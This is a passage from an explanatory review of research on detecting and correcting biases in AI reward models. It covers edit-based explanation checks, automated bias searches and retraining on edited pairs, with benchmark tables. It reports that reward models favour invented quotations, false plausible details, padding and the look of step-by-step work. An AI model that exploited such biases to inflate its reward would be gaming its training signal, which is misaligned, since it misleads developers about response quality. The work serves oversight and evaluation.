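An explanation passes if the scores move in the right direction by any amount. If irrelevant edits raised or lowered each score at random, a quarter of incorrect explanations would pass both checks. On that assumption, a 48% pass rate would be consistent with about 31% correct explanations and 17% that passed by luck. Measuring the size of the changes and repeating the edits with another rewriter would give an overseer a better test.

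He and colleagues compare each edit with the original response, so their checks lack RATE's correction. One of their prompts is a question about why cattle can fly. The lower-scoring response was muddled and at one point suggested that cattle have wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. The explanation attributes the increase to the direct opening, but the edit also added a clear, correct answer. In the higher-scoring response, moving the denial from the start to the end lowered the score from 7.06 to 5.75. This is cleaner evidence that putting the answer first matters, because the edit kept the denial.

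In other examples, the explanation only partly describes the reward model's preference. Two responses tried to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, where the right answer is −1. One worked through several steps and got 24, while the other gave 4 without any working. The reward model preferred the first, and the explainer cited its step-by-step solution. Removing the steps lowered that response's score by 3.6 points, and adding steps to the other raised its score by 1.3. An overseer could learn from this that the model rewards the appearance of step-by-step reasoning, but only after checking the algebra.

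### Searching for unsuspected biases

He and colleagues also used their explainer to look for biases. They took pairs where the reward model's preference differed from people's, kept the explanations that passed both checks, and had a language model group them. For one reward model, this produced six biases, including padding, polished "prestige" language and overly decisive wording. However, GPT-4o had written the initial explanations under instructions that already listed unnecessary length, prestige language and confidence as possible shortcuts, so the explainer may have learned to look for biases that its designers suspected.

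In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) tried to avoid this by not telling their language model that it was looking for biases. They gave it responses with their scores and asked what the responses at one end of the ranking had in common. Other models edited responses to add each proposed attribute, and the researchers kept the attributes that raised the score but led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge the response to be worse. A language model then proposed variations on those attributes, and the process was repeated.

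They applied this to the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model that led RewardBench 2. The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidates, ten of which held up on new prompts with three different rewriters. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. The search found it by accident, when a typo in one response led the language model to propose typos, then repeated words, then extra spacing.

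More seriously, the search found that the reward model favoured invented quotations from officials in responses to questions about made-up events. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader bias and tested edits that added false but plausible details. These edits raised the score by 2.5 on average, while Claude preferred the edited version only 16% of the time. The search's description was accurate but too narrow, and a person had to notice the more general pattern.

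Some of the ten biases are less obviously faults. One is suggesting a mental health professional to someone distressed by a conspiracy theory, which many people would consider sensible. Calling this a bias depends on Claude's judgment and the researchers' manual check. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that LLM judges' preferences can differ sharply from people's.

To find out what the search might miss, Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a reward model. The language model proposed the right attribute most often when the sampled responses included a fair share with it and a fair share without it. It could then detect even weak biases, but it had little chance of proposing an attribute absent from the samples. Repeated variation can find some of these attributes, as it did with the triple spaces. Five rounds of search seemed to work better than one round with the same number of candidates,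 though the researchers ran each version only once.

Other biases are hard to put into words. *One Bias After Another* found that reward models give higher scores to the styles of particular language models. A rewriter could imitate such a style, but the edit would change many things at once, and overseers still wouldn't know which of them raised the score.

### Training on edited responses

Developers can also use edits to correct a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues took preference pairs in which neither response had a given bias, added the bias to the rejected response, and trained the reward model to keep scoring the original preferred response higher. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of large improvements on vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Before this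 training, the reward models had favored lists about as much as people did and sycophancy less than people did, so training them against both was an overcorrection. Bharadwaj and colleagues could detect this because they had human judgments.

He and colleagues used the same approach with the biases their explainer had found. They mixed the edited pairs with an equal number of ordinary ones, and trained a control model on the same total number of ordinary pairs:

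| Benchmark and reward model | Original | Ordinary pairs only | With edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardHackBench, FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RewardHackBench, RM-Mistral | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RewardHackBench, Skywork-Reward-V2 | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench, FsfairX | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| JudgeBiasBench, RM-Mistral | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| JudgeBiasBench, Skywork-Reward-V2 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

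RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench both test resistance to superficial features. On RewardHackBench, ordinary pairs accounted for more than half of the improvement in all three models. The edited pairs helped the two older models most on JudgeBiasBench and made almost no difference to the Skywork model, which started out much stronger. Accuracy on a general benchmark changed by less than two points.

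These methods need a list of biases, but Crome, introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), needs only a list of good qualities, which a language model supplies for each question. Crome edits responses to improve or worsen one quality at a time, such as factual accuracy, and trains the reward model to prefer the better version. It also places pairs of responses under an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie. If a long, neatly formatted answer about exercise and a short, plain one both appear under a question about the capital of Peru, neither answers the question, so length and formatting shouldn't affect which one scores higher.

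Crome improved average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. Srivastava and colleagues assume that the true reward depends only on the qualities in the list, so the method misses any relevant quality the list omits. Some tie labels could also be wrong, since a dangerous answer is worse than a harmless one even if both are off topic. Training this way may make a reward model's scores depend more on the right qualities, but developers would still have to test whether it had.

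### How far the results carry

The effect of an edit can depend on the prompts. Wang and colleagues found that adding a list raised the Skywork model's score by 2.30 on how-to questions and by 0.02 on a broad mixture of prompts. Someone who tested only the broad mixture would have missed the preference. Reber and colleagues found that adding an attribute to responses that lack it can have a very different effect from removing it from responses that have it. Overseers should choose the prompts, responses and direction of editing to match the question they want to answer.

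Average results are more reliable than those for single responses. When Wang and colleagues had different models make the same edit to the same response, the resulting score changes correlated at only about 0.5. Two overseers using different rewriting models could therefore agree about a reward model's general tendencies but explain a single score differently.

Editing one attribute at a time also misses interactions. If a reward model requires both correctness and safety, as in the earlier example, making a wrong, unsafe response correct won't raise its score.

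Testing a single attribute is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite each of 25,000 film reviews twice. Judging the edits can cost more than making them. Wang and colleagues limited their study to one family of reward models because calling Claude was expensive. A trained explainer can propose explanations in one pass, but checking them still requires new edits.

A bias in the reward model's scores may never affect the policy trained on them. Few language models would put three spaces between words often enough for training to reinforce the habit, but invented details are common. Reber and colleagues leave open how the size of an effect on the score relates to the behaviour of a policy trained on that score. Overseers would have to train a policy, or at least select its highest-scoring responses, to find out which biases it picks up.
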